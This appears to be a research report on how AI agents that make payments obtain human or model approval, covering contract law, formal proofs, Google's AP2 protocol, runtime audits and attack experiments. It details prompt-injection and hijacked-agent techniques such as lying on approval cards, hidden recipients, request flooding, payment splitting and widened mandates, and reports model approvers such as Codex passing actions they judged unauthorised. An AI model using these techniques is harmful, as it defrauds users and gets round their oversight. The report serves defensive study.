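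An independent card would help the person who wanted the shirt. If every purchase needed a signed approval, a missing approval would be good evidence that the user had not agreed. But the manager did approve the payment, so in that case the same system would provide evidence against the firm. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* lists two open questions for banks: how to confirm that an agent has authority, and who bears the loss when it makes a mistake. A signed approval largely answers the question about authority, and may put the loss on the customer as a result.

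### Contracts formed by software

The law is much more settled on whether software can make a contract. Nearly every American state has adopted the 1999 model statute called the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no one knew what they did or saw the terms. A program and a person can also form one. Under the official comments, the program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

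The drafters had simple ordering programs in mind. Section 14 contains no exception for an agent hijacked by a stranger, though one could reasonably argue that such an agent is no longer its user's tool. The section leaves the terms of the contract to other law, including the general rules on fraud and mistake.

Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program, such as ordering 100 items instead of ten, can cancel if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. They must also notify the other party promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from anything they received. A supplier can avoid such claims by adding a page on which buyers review their order.

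This right would probably not help the firm with the 36-month renewal, because its own agent made the error. Another part of section 10 is more promising because it covers parties who have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error in transmission that the other would have caught by following it too. The firm and the supplier could agree, for example, that both must confirm the length of any renewal through a separate channel.

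The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract does not lose its validity merely because no person reviewed each step. The parties may agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they have not agreed, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. In either case, an unexpected outcome does not change the attribution.

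Under the model law, however, the other party may not rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This rule fits hijacked agents better than anything in UETA, but it depends heavily on what the other party knew.

### Control over a signature

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 sets separate rules for electronic signatures. Any electronic signature can have legal effect, but only a qualified one automatically has the same effect as a handwritten signature. The signatory must be a natural person, so an AI agent cannot be one. There must also be a high level of confidence that the signatory has sole control over the use of the signing key. Any later change to the signed data must be detectable.

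If the agent can unlock the manager's signing key, it is seriously doubtful that the sole-control requirement is met. An approval on the manager's own phone, where the agent cannot act, fits the requirement much better. Such an approval is a qualified signature only if it also uses a certified device and a certificate from an approved provider.

The device must not alter the document or prevent the signatory from seeing it before signing. This rule is weaker than "what you see is what you sign", because a qualified signature is still valid if the signatory never opened the document.

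The lack of a qualified signature alone is unlikely to release the firm from the renewal. Most commercial contracts in Europe need no particular form, and an ordinary email can be enough. A qualified signature matters mainly for proof and for the few documents that require a handwritten signature.

### The 36-month renewal

The firm's position on the renewal depends partly on who planted the text that changed the term. If the supplier did it, the firm has a strong case under ordinary fraud rules, and under the UNCITRAL rule in countries that have enacted it. If a third party did it, the supplier may have received what looked like a normal acceptance of one of its standard terms. An innocent supplier would have a good argument for holding the firm to 36 months.

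The manager's approval could make the firm's case worse. Without an approval, the firm can say that nobody there expected or wanted the longer term. It can hardly say so if the manager accepted a card that showed "36 months". American courts generally hold people to documents they sign, whether or not they have read them, and a signed receipt tied to the exact file would show which document the manager signed. UETA also allows a party to prove who performed an electronic act by showing how well the security procedure worked, so better security makes an approval harder to deny.

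A card written by the agent leaves more room for dispute. Suppose the card described "the usual renewal" while the signature covered a file with a 36-month term. The firm could argue that the manager had agreed to something else, but the supplier could reply that it never saw the card and was entitled to rely on the acceptance. The card's wording might be the firm's best evidence in a claim against the company that supplied the agent or the approval system. A digest of the tool call cannot reproduce that wording, so the firm needs a system that also stores exactly what the manager saw.

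## Proofs and inspections of approval systems

A signed approval can determine who bears a loss, so a firm has good reason to ask whether an attacker could get one without the manager's agreement. Some researchers have tried to answer this with mathematical proofs about a design. Others have inspected the protocols and toolkits that developers use to build approval steps, and found that many lack protections the proofs assume.

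### What a protocol prover does

Testing can find attacks that work, but it cannot show that none remain. A protocol prover instead considers every sequence of events that a simplified model of the system allows. Tamarin is a widely used prover. According to *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), it takes as input a model of the protocol, a model of the cryptography, and the security properties the protocol should have.

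The messages in such a model are symbols, not strings of bits. A signature is a function of a message and a private key, with an equation that lets anyone who has the public key check it. Rules describe what each participant can do. One rule might let a gateway mark a payment as approved once it receives a valid signature for that payment. Applying the rules in some order produces a list of events called a trace. A security property is a logical statement about all possible traces. Tamarin tries either to prove the statement or to find a trace that violates it, which amounts to an attack. On hard problems it may run indefinitely without doing either.

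In Tamarin's standard attacker model, called Dolev-Yao, the attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, alter and send messages. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which applies Tamarin to an unrelated protocol, explains that the model also assumes perfect encryption, so nobody can read an encrypted message without the key. A proof can therefore rule out flaws in the order and content of messages, but not a weak cipher or a programming mistake.

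### Proofs about the independent card

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin to model their gateway, which generates the approval card from the agent's tool call and has the manager's phone sign a digest of it. The attacker in their model is the agent. It chooses every tool call and every word of explanation, sees everything the gateway returns and every signature from the phone, and can send the gateway any message. The proofs cover any number of sessions.

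The most important property, in slightly simplified notation, is:

Executed(Δ, id) at time j ⇒ Approved(Δ, id) at some time i < j

Δ is the gateway's description of an action, and id is the reference number of the approval. Whenever the gateway executes an action under some reference number, the person must already have approved that same action under that number. Another property limits each approval to one use:

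Executed(id) at time i and Executed(id) at time j ⇒ i = j

The model also covers standing permissions, which let a manager approve similar actions in advance. Tamarin proved that an action can run under such a permission only with the approved tool and recipient, for no more than the approved amount, and no more often than the permission allows.

All 53 statements in the study, called lemmas, had the expected outcome, and the whole check took about three minutes. Some lemmas were expected to fail because they concerned weaker designs or versions with an assumption removed, so the gateway has fewer than 53 proven strengths. Others confirmed that an honest payment can go through. This check is needed because a gateway that never executed anything would also satisfy both formulas above.

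The first formula holds only under the three assumptions already mentioned. Kodathala and colleagues removed them one at a time to see which results depended on each.

| Assumption removed | What fails | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides from the computed text and not from the agent's explanation | The person approved the action that ran | The person's device signed that action, and an outsider can verify the signature |
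| Only the person can register the first approving device | The person approved the action, and the person's device signed it | Each approval allows at most one execution |
| The page shows the card that belongs to what the phone is signing | The person approved the action that ran | The person's device signed that action, and an outsider can verify the signature |

Losing control of device registration does the most damage, because the agent can then approve its own actions. It is also the easiest problem for a firm to prevent. The gateway accepts a person's first device only with a one-time token delivered where the agent can't reach it, and a careful firm would register the manager's phone before connecting the agent to anything.

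The assumption about the page is harder for an outsider to check. Software cannot guarantee the assumption about the person, but a designer can make it more plausible by leaving the agent's explanation off the card.

In two of the three cases, the signature is still valid even though it no longer shows that a person agreed. If the manager relies on the agent's explanation and approves a payment to the wrong account, the phone signs exactly that payment, and anyone with the public key can confirm it. Kodathala and colleagues therefore distinguish between proof that a key signed something and proof that a person agreed to it, which requires all three assumptions. A bank or court that sees only the receipt could easily mistake the first for the second.

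The same distinction appears when the prover examines simpler forms of approval:

| Form of approval | The person approved what ran | The person's device signed what ran | An approval runs at most once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent card on a phone | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Agent-written card on a phone | Fails | Proved | Proved |
| Phone approval that does not name the action | Fails | Fails | Proved |
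| One-time code passed on through the agent's chat | Fails | Not applicable | Proved |
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Fails | Not applicable | Proved |

These results are hardly surprising, because each weaker design omits a part and loses the property that depends on it. The prover adds assurance that, within the model, no unexpected combination of old signatures, parallel sessions and repeated requests gets around the full design. It also makes the assumptions hard to overlook. A company that advertises a "formally verified" approval step should be able to state the assumptions its proof needs.

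### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by agents that Google announced in September 2025. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) lists it as one of four major agent payment standards to appear within about a year. Development continues in the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The first version supports cards and similar methods, and bank transfers are planned for later, so it would suit the office manager's invoice only if the supplier took cards.

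AP2 records authority in mandates, which are signed digital documents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain items. A Payment Mandate shows the user's wallet and the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. When the user is present, a purchase works roughly like this:

1. The agent puts together a cart, and the merchant signs an offer that contains the items and the price.
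2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains the same digest of the merchant's offer, so neither is valid for a different offer.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the purchase to the user and asks for consent. The signature then comes either from the user's own credential or from a key that the agent's provider holds.
4. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
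5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the offer it signed and has its payment processor take the money.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

The trusted surface is AP2's version of an independent display. The specification forbids any language model from handling the surface's communication or doing its work. The agent still assembles the mandates, but it cannot change the merchant's offer without changing the digest. If the supplier in the invoice example sold its renewal through AP2 and included the term in the offer, the trusted surface could show "36 months" from a document the supplier had signed.

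But the trusted surface does not have to be independent of the company that supplies the agent. One organisation may fill several or all of AP2's roles, and the documentation gives the example of an agent provider building the trusted surface into its own app. This protects the user from a hijacked model as long as the app keeps the model separate from the trusted surface. It offers less protection from a dishonest provider or a flaw in the app, especially if the provider also holds the signing key.

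AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. The user approves "open" mandates that contain conditions, such as buying a pair of shoes only once the price falls below $100. *ActWithin* (2026) notes that the conditions can also include a total budget and a maximum number of purchases. The agent must first repeat back what it believes the user wants, and the user confirms this with a fingerprint or similar check. The open mandates name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final, "closed" mandates itself, and the merchant and the wallet check these against the user's conditions. A merchant who is unsure what the user wants can insist that the user return to confirm.

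In this arrangement nobody checks the final purchase beforehand, so the user depends on the conditions. The agent's summary of the task is a poor basis for approving them, because a hijacked agent could summarise the task correctly and still propose conditions that are too broad. The trusted surface needs to show the user the conditions themselves and identify any that are missing.

Google's AP2 *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It argues that enforcing the conditions keeps the worst financial and logical consequences "strictly bounded". This is sensible, but how tight the bound is depends on the conditions someone has set.

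### Valid signatures for the wrong purchase

Outside researchers have examined AP2 in several ways. According to Kodathala and colleagues, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Tamarin and found "consistency issues" in AP2 and three other protocols. In protocol analysis, that term usually means that participants finish with different views of the same transaction. Such a flaw lies in the messages, so the designers can fix it by changing the protocol.

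Kodathala and colleagues tested the code that checks AP2's mandates, and it rejected every attempt they ran to change or stretch what a mandate allowed. Outside that code, they found that the sample approval display does not always distinguish between two different payees, and that a total budget works only if the developer keeps a record of earlier payments. Neither weakness breaks a signed mandate. The display problem still matters because AP2 relies on what the user sees, and developers often start from sample code.

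A more basic difficulty is that a mandate can be perfectly valid and still authorise something the user did not want. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) pointed this out for the first version of AP2: the cryptographic checks protect the execution of a purchase but do not prevent manipulation of the reasoning that led to it. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026 with new protection against the reuse of mandates. They assumed that the cryptography is sound, that developers follow AP2's rules for it, and that the trusted surface contains no language model. Even so, they listed 48 threats:

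| What the attacker corrupts | Threats |
|---|---|
| The material from which the agent forms a mandate | 10 |
| The link between a signature and the party responsible for it | 9 |
| The software, models and directories that AP2 relies on | 13 |
| The state of a transaction, for example whether someone has already used a mandate | 9 |
| The records needed to settle a dispute | 7 |

Eight of the 48 received a "high" risk score in at least one of the five ways of deploying AP2 that Aviv and colleagues considered. The score comes from a published formula:

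score = (severity + agent factors) / 2 × 0.97

Severity is a conventional rating from 0 to 10. The agent factors, also from 0 to 10, measure how much worse an autonomous agent makes the threat, and the 0.97 reflects that the attacks had been demonstrated but had not occurred in real use. Corrupting what the agent reads before a mandate exists scored 8.3 on severity and 6.5 on agent factors, for a result of 7.2, just above the threshold of 7.0. Reusing an old mandate was more severe, at 8.9, but scored only 6.3 overall in the simplest deployment because it depends less on the agent. The other 40 threats therefore still matter to a firm that wants to know where it could lose money. The scores assume that the firm has added no defences of its own.

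Aviv and colleagues had no complete public deployment of AP2 to work with, so they built a test system and demonstrated all eight high-risk threats on it. In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for at most $50 and ended up approving a mandate for up to $80 with no restriction on who received the money. The user saw the wider limits and a plausible reason for them, and agreed, so the attack did not depend on the trusted surface hiding anything.

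Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state plainly when a mandate does not restrict the payee, and reject any limit above the one the user gave. The last check requires more than an accurate display, because the software must compare the limit with the user's original request. This is easy if the user stated a limit of $50, but few people express everything they want in numbers.

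Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured how often text from a merchant could lead to a bad purchase or a leak. They used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run on by default. In 90% of attempts the agent fetched another user's payment details, in 56% it built a cart that did not match what the user had seen, and in 73.3% it chose a more expensive product than the user wanted. All 17 Google models they tried could be steered to a more expensive product. One of the two models from other companies was steered only 1.2% of the time, so training can evidently help.

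Louck and colleagues also found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no conditions, although its security document relies on them. The sample for absent users does limit the payee and the amount. A present user's approval of the actual cart could justify the difference, but it leaves the user's attention as the only safeguard.

In tests, the proposed defence blocked the leaks and the mismatched carts without stopping any legitimate purchases. It could not block the expensive choices, because the cart, the listing and the signatures all matched, so it flags spending that the user did not authorise and asks the user to confirm it. Stating a budget in advance avoids many of these requests. For the office manager, the equivalent would be to state the amount, the supplier's known account and the 12-month term before the agent opens the mailbox.

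### Ten toolkits for building agents

Most approval steps do not follow a specification as detailed as AP2. Developers usually build agents with a runtime, a toolkit that runs the loop between the model and its tools. Many runtimes can pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of these runtimes to examine how much protection an approval provides when a system asks for one. Yao and colleagues had already found that many applications never ask by default.

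The researchers wrote a test program for each of nine of the ten runtimes and ran it with a stand-in for the model, so that the results did not depend on any particular model's behavior. OpenClaw, the tenth, requires a real model, so they read its code instead. One runtime had no approval feature and two had more than one kind, so the counts below are of approval mechanisms, not runtimes.

| Property | Basis | Result |
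|---|---|---|
| The approved action is the one that runs | 8 mechanisms tested | 3 passed, 1 partial, 4 failed |
| An approval works only once | 7 mechanisms tested | 2 passed, 5 partial |
| The runtime limits floods of requests | 7 mechanisms tested | None did |
| An outsider can verify the approval later | Reading of code and documentation | No runtime offered this |
| Trusted software writes what the approver sees | Reading of code and documentation | Mostly left to the developer |

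The mechanisms in OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen and the developer kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) satisfied the first property. Google's Agent Development Kit satisfied it in part, because it held up against someone who could resume a paused agent but not against someone who could also change its stored records. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one of CrewAI's mechanisms failed, though the researchers rated the CrewAI problem minor.

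If the firm had built its invoice agent on one of the runtimes that failed, the manager could approve a payment to the right account and the money could still go elsewhere. The attacker would need some access to the paused agent or its software, which a planted sentence in an email does not provide alone. Kodathala and colleagues assume that a hijacked agent controls everything on its own machine, which is fair for an agent that can run commands but pessimistic for one with only a mailbox and a payment tool.

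The runtimes differed least in how they handled floods of requests. In all five that have a built-in pause, the model could raise 20 requests for approval in a single turn, and nothing slowed it down. An attacker can exploit this if the manager starts approving requests just to clear them. A developer can add a limit fairly easily, but has to know that the runtime lacks one.

A system can pass a check on one property and still have a serious weakness elsewhere. The MCP kit passed the check on binding because the details of the action stay with the tool and cannot change after approval. In a separate test, however, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests. The kit relays whatever text the tool supplies, and the tool's author may not be trustworthy. Under MCP's specification, developers are already supposed to use a different method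 for sensitive requests.

Kodathala and colleagues considered Microsoft's design the strongest of the outside designs they tested. It binds each single-use approval to the whole action and does not accept a language model's answer where a person has to approve. It leaves the developer to limit the number of requests. In the same tests, their own gateway resisted every attack an agent could mount. Because they designed both the gateway and the attacks, that result deserves less weight than the failures they found elsewhere. They have published the code and the proofs, so others can repeat the checks.

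These findings apply to particular versions and to the approval features as documented. A skilled developer can close several of the gaps, and an update can close or reopen them. Earlier research had reported Agno's binding problem in versions up to 3.0.9. When Kodathala and colleagues tested version 3.1.3, the binding problem was still there, although an approval no longer ran twice in the ordinary case.

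### What the companies document

Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for the best-known commercial products, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, but did not run them in their audit. For such products, the companies' own documentation is the main public evidence of when an agent asks for approval and who writes the request.

ChatGPT's agent pauses before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase, according to OpenAI's guide from November 2025. The company says it "often" designs agents to ask before consequential actions, such as sending an email. On sensitive sites such as a bank's, a "Watch Mode" requires the user to keep the page open and stops the agent if the user moves to another tab. This lets the user see the real page as well as the agent's description of it, but watching takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The guide does not specify whether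 the agent or separate software writes the confirmation. With the newer ChatGPT Wallet, protection against a hijacked agent depends on whether the items and total that the user reviews come from the shop's checkout or from the agent.

Anthropic's users choose which actions need approval, such as sending a calendar invitation, but the company's guide does not state who writes the approval request. In Plan Mode, Claude itself writes the plan that the user edits and approves. Kodathala and colleagues note that deployed agents already send some approvals to a model instead of a person, and cite Anthropic's announcement that "auto mode" is now the default in Claude Code.

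Google's built-in policies for developers are more specific about when a person has to confirm a step, including payments and contracts. The developer's application carries out the actions, so the developer can largely decide what the person sees. AP2 goes further by excluding language models from the trusted surface, but it is a standard for other companies to implement, so a shopper would have to find out whether a particular app follows it.

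A buyer comparing these products would therefore learn a fair amount about when an agent asks for confirmation but little about where the text of the request comes from. This omission is significant for payments. A company could fix it by stating in one sentence of its documentation which parts of the confirmation its software copies from the pending action and which parts the model writes.

### What proofs and inspections cannot show

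The Tamarin proof covers a model of the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that a firm would run. The model assumes, for instance, that two different actions never produce the same card. In the real gateway, that depends on how the code formats names, amounts and unusual characters. The researchers tested this but did not prove it. The model also leaves out free text that a standing permission allows to vary, such as the message accompanying a payment. It contains no actions that bypass the gateway, so the proof does not cover payments the agent makes another way.

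A prover can check an action against what a person wanted only if someone has stated that wish as a condition in the model. Tamarin can prove that the manager approved a 36-month renewal before the gateway accepted it, but if the manager wanted 12 months and nobody stated that, the proof will not reveal the mismatch. A formal analysis of AP2 has the same limit, so a protocol without any consistency issues could still process the payment for the $80 camera.

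A failed test during an inspection is solid evidence about one version of one product, but a pass shows only that the product resisted the attacks the inspectors tried. Documentation is even weaker evidence because it describes how a company intends its software to behave, not how the software behaves under attack. Inspections also do not show how often attackers exploit a gap, or how much money a firm would lose if they did.

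The least certain part of the structure is probably the assumption that the person decides from the computed text. The proof treats this assumption as either true or false. A real manager with a phone and a full inbox will sometimes decide from that text and sometimes not, and only a study of people can measure how often.

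## Experiments with a hijacked agent and a simulated approver

Kodathala and colleagues had no human participants either. They tested approval steps under attack by simulating the approver with simple rules and, in one experiment, with language models. Such tests can show whether a request contains enough information for a careful approver to stop an attack, but not how many real approvers are that careful.

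### The set-up

The experiments assume that the attacker has already hijacked the agent. A script, not a language model, makes the tool calls that a hijacked agent might make, so the results do not depend on how well any particular model resists injection. The experiments compare nine arrangements, from no approval to an independent approval card on a phone. All nine run on the same gateway and differ only in which protections they leave out. An attack succeeds if the payment, email or file change appears in a simulated ledger, regardless of what the agent reports.

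Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 trials of 28 scripted attacks. In one, the agent describes the email its user wanted while sending a different one to the attacker. In another, it tries to make an $80 payment twice with one approval.

The experiments also replayed 609 pairs of tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 629 pairs in full, according to *PromptArmor* (2025). Each pair combines an ordinary task with a malicious one. The script inserts the malicious calls just before the last important step of the ordinary task. The 609 pairs share only 26 malicious tasks, so the results are less precise than results from 609 independent pairs would be.

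Five rules stand in for the person:

| Simulated approver | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Exact | Compares the whole card with the action the task calls for |
| Skimming | Reads the main fields and warnings, and misses some differences |
| Careless | Approves without reading 30% of the time, and otherwise compares exactly |
| Tired | Becomes more likely to approve with every request in a session |
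| Trusting | Decides from the agent's words whenever they are shown |

The exact approver is better than any person would be. The skimming approver overlooks a changed name in an email address 20% of the time and a plainly different web host 5% of the time. These rates are assumptions, so the results show what would happen if people made mistakes at roughly these rates.

### Attacks after the approval

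Four of the scripted attacks take place only after the approver has agreed. The agent changes the details of the call, reuses an old approval, extends a standing permission to a new recipient, or makes an approved file name lead to a different file. All four worked every time when the approver's phone confirmed the session without naming the action. None worked against the full design, in which the gateway executes only the stored call. A one-time code did not stop the agent from changing the details or the file, because the code is not tied to a particular call.

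Kodathala and colleagues expected this result, since binding is meant to prevent such changes. It holds no matter how attentive the approver is, so binding is the most dependable part of the design.

### When the agent lies

Binding does not help if the approver agrees to the wrong action. In the AgentDojo replay, the agent requested the malicious action while claiming to carry out the next step of the user's task. The attack succeeded against the exact approver 54% of the time with an agent-written card (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%) and 3% of the time with an independent card (0% to 11%).

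| Tasks | Agent-written card, exact approver | Independent card, exact approver | Independent card, trusting approver | Independent card without the agent's words, trusting approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 67% | 0% | 67% | 1% |
| Office work | 46% | 0% | 46% | 2% |
| Travel | 30% | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Workplace chat | 80% | 19% | 80% | 20% |
| All | 54% | 3% | 54% | 5% |

The lie did not always work even with the agent-written card, probably because some tasks only involve looking something up, which gives the agent no expected action to imitate. The attacks that succeeded against the exact approver with the independent card all involved actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as opening a web page.

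The exact approver always knows what the card should contain, including the right account in the banking tasks. The office manager could match it only by knowing the supplier's account number or looking it up somewhere reliable. The skimming approver is a little closer to a real reader. In the scripted version of the lie, it let the attack through every time when the agent wrote the card and 10% of the time when the card was independent.

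The results for the trusting approver, which decides from the agent's explanation, are more worrying. The independent card by Kodathala and colleagues still includes that explanation, in a box labelled as untrusted. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time with both the independent card and an agent-written one. When the researchers removed the box, the rate fell to 5%.

This result may exaggerate the danger, because the simulation treats the box's contents as always visible, but an approver has to open the box to see them. Still, it supports leaving the explanation off payment cards and quoting the user's own instruction instead.

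### A shorter card

Kodathala and colleagues tested a display that showed only the payee and the amount, the two details that European dynamic linking requires. With the skimming approver and an agent that described its actions truthfully, attacks succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% with the full card. Most of the missing information concerned emails, where the harm may be in the text or in an extra recipient.

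On banking tasks, the short display was nearly good enough for the exact approver, which let through 1% of attacks when the agent lied. The trusting approver had to rely on the displayed fields because it saw nothing written by the agent. It let through 16% of attacks with the short display and 1% with the full card without the agent's explanation. The extra fields therefore seem worth having even for payments.

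### No measured gain from a second device

Sending the card to a phone made no measurable difference compared with having trusted software display it on the agent's own computer, without a signature. Kodathala and colleagues found identical results throughout the AgentDojo replay and in 137 of 140 comparisons in the scripted trials.

The other three comparisons differed because only the phone version offered to "allow similar" actions in future. This helped the skimming approver, because the permission covered only the recipient it had already accepted. The agent's attempt to extend the permission to someone else failed every time, whereas the same request on an ordinary card succeeded 20% of the time. With the careless approver, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless tap also approved later actions.

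No experiment interfered with the computer's display, so the experiments could not show the benefit of using a phone. An attacker who takes over the computer cannot control the phone, and the phone's signature lets an outsider verify the approval later. A firm whose agent can run arbitrary commands on the manager's laptop has good reason to want a separate device. If the agent runs on a provider's server and has only a mailbox and a payment tool, the manager's laptop is already a separate device, and a trusted window on it might work nearly as well as a phone.

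### Floods, fatigue and actions nobody asks about

An agent can also keep asking until the approver makes a mistake. In the flooding trials, it could send up to 30 different malicious requests in one session. Without limits on requests, the skimming approver eventually accepted one in every trial. With the gateway's limits, which include a lockout after three refusals, the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials.

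The formula for repeated attempts gives a similar figure. If an approver misses each bad request with probability 0.2, the chance of missing at least one of three is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 49%

With 30 requests, the attacker's chance is 99.9%. If the approver missed only 5%, three requests would give the attacker about a 14% chance, so the measured result depends heavily on the error rate Kodathala and colleagues assumed. The simulated approver's error rate also stays the same after it refuses two strange payments in a row, whereas a real manager might stop the agent and call someone. Still, limiting requests only reduces the attacker's chances.

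Another experiment, with 21,840 trials, varied how often the gateway asked. Each request in a session of ten tasks made the tired approver more likely to accept the next one. Under the researchers' middle assumption about fatigue, the attack success rates were:

| When the gateway asks | Attack success per session |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| About everything | 35% |
| Only about amounts and new payees | 31% |

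With the selective policy, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions the gateway did not send for approval. The approver therefore did much better on the requests it received, but more attacks never reached it. The best policy depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, so these figures do not show that a selective policy is better. For a firm mainly worried about payments, requiring approval for every new payee still seems a sensible starting point.

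Two scripted attacks succeeded with every form of approval because the policy never required approval for the actions involved. In one, the agent divided 500 dollars into ten payments to a known payee, each too small to require approval. A combined limit on recent payments stopped this attack completely. In the other, the agent saved a note to its memory and claimed that the user had asked for it. The gateway accepted this claim without checking it, which the researchers now advise against.

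In the simulation, requiring approval did not block any of the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, which needed an average of 0.75 approval requests each. Asking for confirmation can also allow tasks that a stricter system would refuse. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested a system that compares the details of each tool call with what the user intended. Harmless tasks succeeded 46.7% of the time when the system could not ask for confirmation and 93.3% when it could. A real deployment would probably do worse, because Ameur and colleagues gave the system a correct statement of the user's intent and did not study how people would answer the questions.

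### Language models as approvers

Some products already let a model approve actions, partly because people tire of frequent requests, as Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the mode became the default on several subscription plans but was still opt-in for large companies when this was announced.

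Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from nine companies as approvers. Each model saw the user's original request and one proposed action, with instructions to approve only what the user had asked for. The proposed actions included 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions that looked somewhat suspicious. The models judged each action under three conditions, seeing either the agent's description, an independent card with the agent's explanation, or the same card without the explanation. They made 6,120 decisions in total.

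The 15 models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the independent card. Every model improved. The weakest went from 13% to 90%, and several reached 100%. In one case, the agent sent the report that the user wanted to the right person but added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved this when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card.

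The 30% figure reflects missing information more than poor judgment. Some attacks and harmless actions had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart. When the agent's description included a suspicious web address, the models caught the attack 96% of the time even without a card.

On the card, the models did worst when the attacker had replaced a detail with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped. They caught 88% of these attacks, but this figure is rough because there were only three examples of this type. This type most resembles the invoice case, but in these tests the user's request contained the correct detail for comparison.

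Once the models had the card, the agent's explanation hardly affected their decisions, unlike those of the simulated trusting approver. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. A model that can read the real details seems to use them, although an attacker could presumably write a more persuasive explanation than the ones in this test.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless actions when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw only the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of real messages. The models objected to sending a placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw does not explain the high catch rate. The models would still have caught 92% of the attacks if every refused attack where a model mentioned the placeholder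 were counted as a miss.

### When the request leaves out the rule

Tests of real products were much less encouraging. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the model approvers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. These approvers saw the actual tool calls, so an agent's false description did not cause the poor results.

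The tasks included cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files. The correct answer to each task limited which items the agent could touch, but the user's request often left that limit out. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a project without mentioning that it should delete only the user's own files.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
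|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The rows do not rank the approvers fairly, because each approver judged the actions of its own agent. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. Approvers were not given the rule in those cases, so it is hard to fault them for not enforcing it.

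Yang and colleagues then added one statement of the limits to each request and asked the approvers to judge the same 132 actions again. The approvers accepted between 8% and 26% of the forbidden actions, down from between 67% and 92%, and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the complete tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

More capable models did not reliably help. A stronger model in Claude Code's approver refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the approver's second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the errors appeared to fall from ten to one. More information about the files and jobs also did not help overall until the request included the limits. When nine models were given the same test, stating the limits reduced wrong approvals from 58% to 9%, and adding the tools' output reduced them to 2%.

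Codex sometimes recognised that the user had not authorised an action but approved it anyway. In one run where the limits were stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, and approved 16 of them. In its reasons, it usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. An approver for payments should not work this way, because even a small payment to a stranger needs the user's authorisation.

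Clear requests can also make the agent itself harder to hijack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates and adapts attacks, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence on banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action most open, and 13.9% of the time when the request was fully specified. This is another reason for the office manager to state the account and the term at the start. A request to "pay the invoice" also gives a model approver no account to compare with the one on the card.

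### The browser study

Irshad and colleagues built their card into a working browser and let language models operate it, which is more realistic than using a script. They created 24 test pages, 13 with attacks and 11 with ordinary tasks. One attack page had a contact form that also sent the user's message to an outsider. Another had a button labelled "Save draft" that made a transfer.

| Form of confirmation | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
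|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Text taken from the web page's own label | 72% | 77% |
| Independent card | 0% | 78% |
| Independent card, without marking page text as untrusted for the model | 0% | 77% |

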